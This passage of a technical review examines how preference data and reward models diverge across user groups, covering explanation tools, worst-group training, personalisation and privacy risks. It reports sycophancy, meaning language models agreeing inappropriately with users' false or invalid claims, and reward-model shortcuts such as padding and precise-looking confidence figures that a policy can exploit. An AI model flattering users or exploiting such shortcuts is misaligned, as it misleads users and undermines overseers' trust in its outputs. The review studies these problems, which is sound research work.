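| The groups differ even with the same instructions | People |
| The groups agree whatever the instructions | Prompts and responses in the original datasets |

If the researchers also recorded demographic traits and repeated some of the pairs, they could compare how often people disagree with their own earlier answers, with others in their group, and with people in other groups. Demographic subgroups would be worth a separate ranking only if disagreement were clearly more common between groups than within them. Scoring the same pairs with a reward model would show which of the differences it had learned.

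## Finding the cause of a divergence and choosing a response

A subgroup that holds up on fresh prompts still needs an explanation, because the right response depends on the cause. These are the main explanations to test:

| Explanation | Observation that supports it | Observation that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| People in the subgroup want something different | Given the same pairs and instructions, they choose differently from other people, and repeat their choices later | The difference disappears when both groups judge the same pairs |
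| The task calls for a different response | Changing the prompt while keeping the responses fixed reverses most people's choices, whatever group they belong to | Only one group's choices change, or nobody's do |
| Labellers followed different instructions | Assigning the instructions at random reproduces the reversal | The reversal remains when everyone has the same instructions |
| The labels are poor | Careful relabelling by several people removes the reversal | New annotators working independently reproduce it |
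| The reward model learned a shortcut | People's choices do not reverse, and editing an irrelevant feature changes the model's ranking | People's choices reverse too, or the edit has no effect |

Looking at people's choices is the fastest way to narrow the list of possible causes. If only the reward model's ranking reverses, the model has learned a shortcut or had too few training examples of this kind. If people's choices reverse too, the other four explanations remain possible. Random carelessness cannot reverse a majority, so poor labels are a possible cause only if many annotators made the same mistake, such as choosing the more confident of two legal answers without checking either.

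Existing datasets seldom separate these explanations. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three datasets agreed with the user. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
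|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Arena voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, and Community Alignment's annotators did not. The −2.3 may be due to chance, since the table includes any cell with more than 100 comparisons. But as in the conflict over refusals, the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, so most of the explanations above could account for the contrast.

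In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied only the instructions, although the judge was a language model. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, they trained one small model with a judge instructed to emphasise the value and another with a judge instructed to emphasise its opposite. On average, the first group of models agreed with the user inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%, and the first model had the higher rate in all 20 pairs. They chose values likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that instructions can cause a divergence but not how often they do.

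### Tools that propose causes

The contrastive explanations described earlier test a fixed list of 15 attributes. RewardExplainer, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), instead trains a language model to write its own explanations of a reward model's preferences:

1. For a pair of responses, the explainer names behaviours that are more evident in the higher-scoring one, such as breaking a procedure into steps.
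2. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited responses. An explanation passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
4. Direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer to favour explanations that passed over ones that failed.

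He and colleagues tested three explainers on three reward models, with 300 new response pairs and three explanations per pair. They also checked whether the explanations could predict which response the reward model preferred. The ranges cover all the reward models and explainers:

| Method | Explanations that passed both edits | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 19–23% | 72–74% |
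| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| RewardExplainer before step 4 | 25–40% | 61–80% |
| RewardExplainer after step 4 | 38–48% | 82–92% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed, so each one is a hypothesis for the analyst to test. The analyst should also score some irrelevant edits for comparison, because these can move both scores in the expected directions by chance.

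In the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the method identified six possible shortcuts, including padding, restating the user's details and adding precise-looking confidence figures. He and colleagues then added such features to responses that people had rejected and retrained the model to keep scoring those responses below the better ones. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the shortcuts.

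To investigate a subgroup, an analyst could collect explanations from pairs inside and outside it, then test each one on new pairs from both groups. A behaviour that raises the score in one group and lowers it in the other is a candidate cause. If a behaviour has the same effect in both groups, the divergence may come from the responses instead, as with the hypothetical model that always preferred answers near 200 words.

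ARGO, from OpenAI, describes a reward model as a whole. A language model writes rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, and a second language model uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics whose judgements come closest to the reward model's. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the objective is

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{reward model}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big].$$

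Because the objective compares probabilities, a rubric must also reproduce how strongly the reward model prefers a response.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on choices by experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for ordinary users ranked concrete output, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and favoured accepting the user's premise. The experts' rubric favoured exact compliance with instructions, factual care and short refusals. The two groups judged different prompts and responses, so their preferences may not be the only reason the rubrics differ.

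For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's judgements reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on people's choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths over noise in those choices. This smoothing makes the model easier to explain, but it could also remove a small group's real preference.

ARGO currently learns one rubric per domain, which its developers say can be too coarse when preferences vary within a domain. An analyst could run it separately on a subgroup and its complement, keeping the reward model fixed, and then swap the rubrics. If the complement's rubric predicts the reward model's choices in the subgroup as well as the subgroup's own rubric does, the differences in wording mean little. If it does much worse, the criteria that differ are worth testing with edits. Both tools explain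 only the reward model, so the analyst still needs human choices to decide whether people want the same thing.

### Correcting the data or adding context

If the labels are poor, the pairs need relabelling, preferably by several annotators each. If labellers followed different instructions, developers can separate the labels by instruction or include the instruction in the reward model's input. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, it needs new training pairs in which the shortcut favours the worse response, like those He and colleagues used for retraining. If the task calls for a different response and the reward model already ranks that response first, nothing needs fixing. If the model ranks it lower even though the prompt contains the relevant information, more training examples of that task may be enough.

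More data of the same kind will not help if the preference depends on something the reward model never receives, such as the user's expertise. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, earlier work from 2024, analyses what happens when a model has to infer such a context $z$. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two responses, $\Delta_z$ the difference in context $z$, and let hats mark the model's estimates. Then

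$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|.$$

The first sum is the error in scoring responses when the context is known, and the second is the error in inferring the context. Suppose that concise answers lead detailed ones by 1.39 points for hurried users and trail by 0.85 for others, and the model estimates both figures correctly. If 10% of the users behind a given prompt are hurried but the model weights them at 30%, its estimate of the average difference is off by 0.45. All of this error comes from the second sum, so stating the context would remove it.

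On the paper's preference-reversal data, a reward model based on Mistral-7B was right 51.0% of the time without the context, no better than guessing. Adding the context raised its accuracy to 86.7%, and fine-tuning on such examples raised it to 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset and made the contexts easy to apply, so accuracy would probably be lower in real use. On 1,000 real Arena votes, adding a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and responses improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%.

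Context can also come from a person's earlier choices. The researchers invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses to fit each one, and then inferred the profiles from samples of those choices. Average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. For one user, the model was right only 31.3% of the time without a profile, so it usually preferred the response this user would have rejected. A profile inferred from 32 choices raised accuracy for this user to 76.4%.

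### Training for groups with different preferences

When groups want different things and one language model has to serve them all, developers must decide how to trade their preferences off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also earlier work, proposed training for the worst-off group. Their method sorts annotators into clusters with similar choices, fits a reward model $r_u$ to each cluster $u$, and trains the language model to maximise the lowest average reward:

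$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

They first showed how a single reward model fails a minority, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

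Most of the damage occurs by a ratio of 2:1, so a group can lose out without being small.

The evidence that MaxMin training solves the problem is weaker. For these two groups, the MaxMin-trained model's responses beat the starting model's 57.5% and 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% after training with a single reward model on data split 10:1. But the MaxMin training data appear to have been split evenly. With evenly split data, training with a single reward model gave 56.0% and 52.0%. There were only 50 test prompts, so the remaining differences could be chance.

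The objective also compares reward scores between groups, but each reward model's zero point is arbitrary and could change which group counts as worst off. Developers therefore need a common scale, such as each group's gain over the starting model, and choosing one is partly a value judgement.

A small group also provides little data for a reward model of its own. SharedRep-RLHF, by Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), learns a set of features from everyone's choices and gives each group its own weights on them. The groups share what they have in common, such as a liking for correct answers, and differ in how much each feature counts. In simulations with two groups, the minority gave the trained models these average scores, where higher is better:

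| Minority's share of data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the minority's true preferences gave 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for maths. Sharing features helped most when the minority was tiny, but on maths it did worse than separate reward models once the minority supplied 15% of the data. The maths results are erratic, since MaxMin scored lower with 5% minority data than with 1%. The researchers also designed both tasks so that the groups had something in common, which favours sharing features.

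### Adapting to one person

Group labels are unnecessary if a reward model can learn a new user's preferences from a few examples. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained transformers to predict a person's next choice from their previous ones without retraining. They proved that a simple one-layer version makes lasting errors for some people if it is given only their choices, however many there are. Adding response times removes these errors because, under their model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the strength of preference.

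With GPT-2 as the transformer, adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on simulated people unlike those in training. On real food choices by 42 participants, adding them raised accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples per person, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

Sun and colleagues' proof does not support their conclusion that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient. Under the Bradley–Terry model they assume, logistic regression on one person's choices would recover that person's preferences with enough data. The limit comes from their simplified transformer. Response times may still reduce the number of examples needed, though nobody appears to have tested the method on long written answers.

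Personalised scoring of language models' answers is still unreliable. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 between several small reward models' scores and human ratings of personalised responses. Much larger language models acting as judges did about as well. Trained annotators agreed only moderately, which limits how closely any single score could match their ratings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that user profiles contain useful information, but larger models were not consistently better at using it.

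### Whether to personalise or aggregate

The case for personalising is that the average user may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the majority view is wrong for 40% of its users whenever the question comes up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that adapting to each person helps this minority without making answers worse for the majority. Satisfaction surveys would not detect the minority's loss, because people have no better-fitting model to compare with. The paper also cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LaMP draws on text that users wrote themselves, such as reviews and emails. The gains may therefore reflect better imitation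 of a person's writing more than better answers.

The main argument for aggregating preferences is that it gives everyone a model with the same standards. Regulators and researchers can audit one model far more easily than a billion variants, and people can expect it to treat them alike. Pooling many people's choices also averages out passing moods and careless answers, whereas a personal reward model has few choices to learn from. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a personal reward model, warns that this scarcity of data makes the model more prone to overfitting and easier for a language model to exploit.

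The most direct evidence of harm concerns sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models a paragraph about the user before a message that invited unwarranted agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average when the paragraph described the person the message was written for. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to provoke agreement, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. The experiment put profiles in prompts and did not test personalised reward models.

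Gârbacea proposes limiting what can vary. Style, tone, length and technical level would adapt freely, sensitive and value-laden topics would need safeguards, and facts and safety would stay the same for everyone. This seems right for the divergences that are easiest to act on, such as whether users prefer lists or prose. But some preferences involve both style and facts. For example, a warm, validating tone may amount to agreement when the user says something false.

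Groups may also disagree less than forced choices suggest. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether responses were acceptable, with three responses and three participants per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two responses. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several valid cultural viewpoints. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The study does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable. Before building separate models for two groups, developers should therefore ask each group whether it would accept the other's favourite. If both groups accept the same answer, developers can keep the aggregate model.

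### Risks of acting on a subgroup

Adapting answers to a user's group also produces errors. Suppose that 60% of people over 60 want concise answers, compared with 40% of younger people. Giving every older user concise answers would be wrong for the other 40% of older users, who might reasonably resent the assumption. A stated preference or a setting the user can change is a better basis for adapting than age.

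A system that adapts to a group must know or infer who belongs to it. Gârbacea notes that political views, health conditions and sexual orientation can be predicted from seemingly harmless preferences. Publishing a finding about a small subgroup can also expose its members. In the Vienna survey of university choices, one leaf held eight students, so anyone who knew which students spoke both Italian and Spanish could have learned something about their preferences. Setting a larger minimum size for published subgroups reduces this risk, as does deleting personal descriptors after the analysis.

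Some preferences are real and stable, but a model still should not serve them. Arena voters' liking for agreement with invalid moral claims and their dislike of refusals to toxic requests may be examples. Training for the worst-off group could make this problem worse, because a group that wants harmful answers will have low rewards for as long as the model refuses, and the objective will keep pushing the model towards giving those answers. Developers therefore need to decide which preferences a model should not serve before they train on a subgroup's choices. They also need to test accuracy and safety separately afterwards, because the subgroup's own reward model will not penalise a loss of either.
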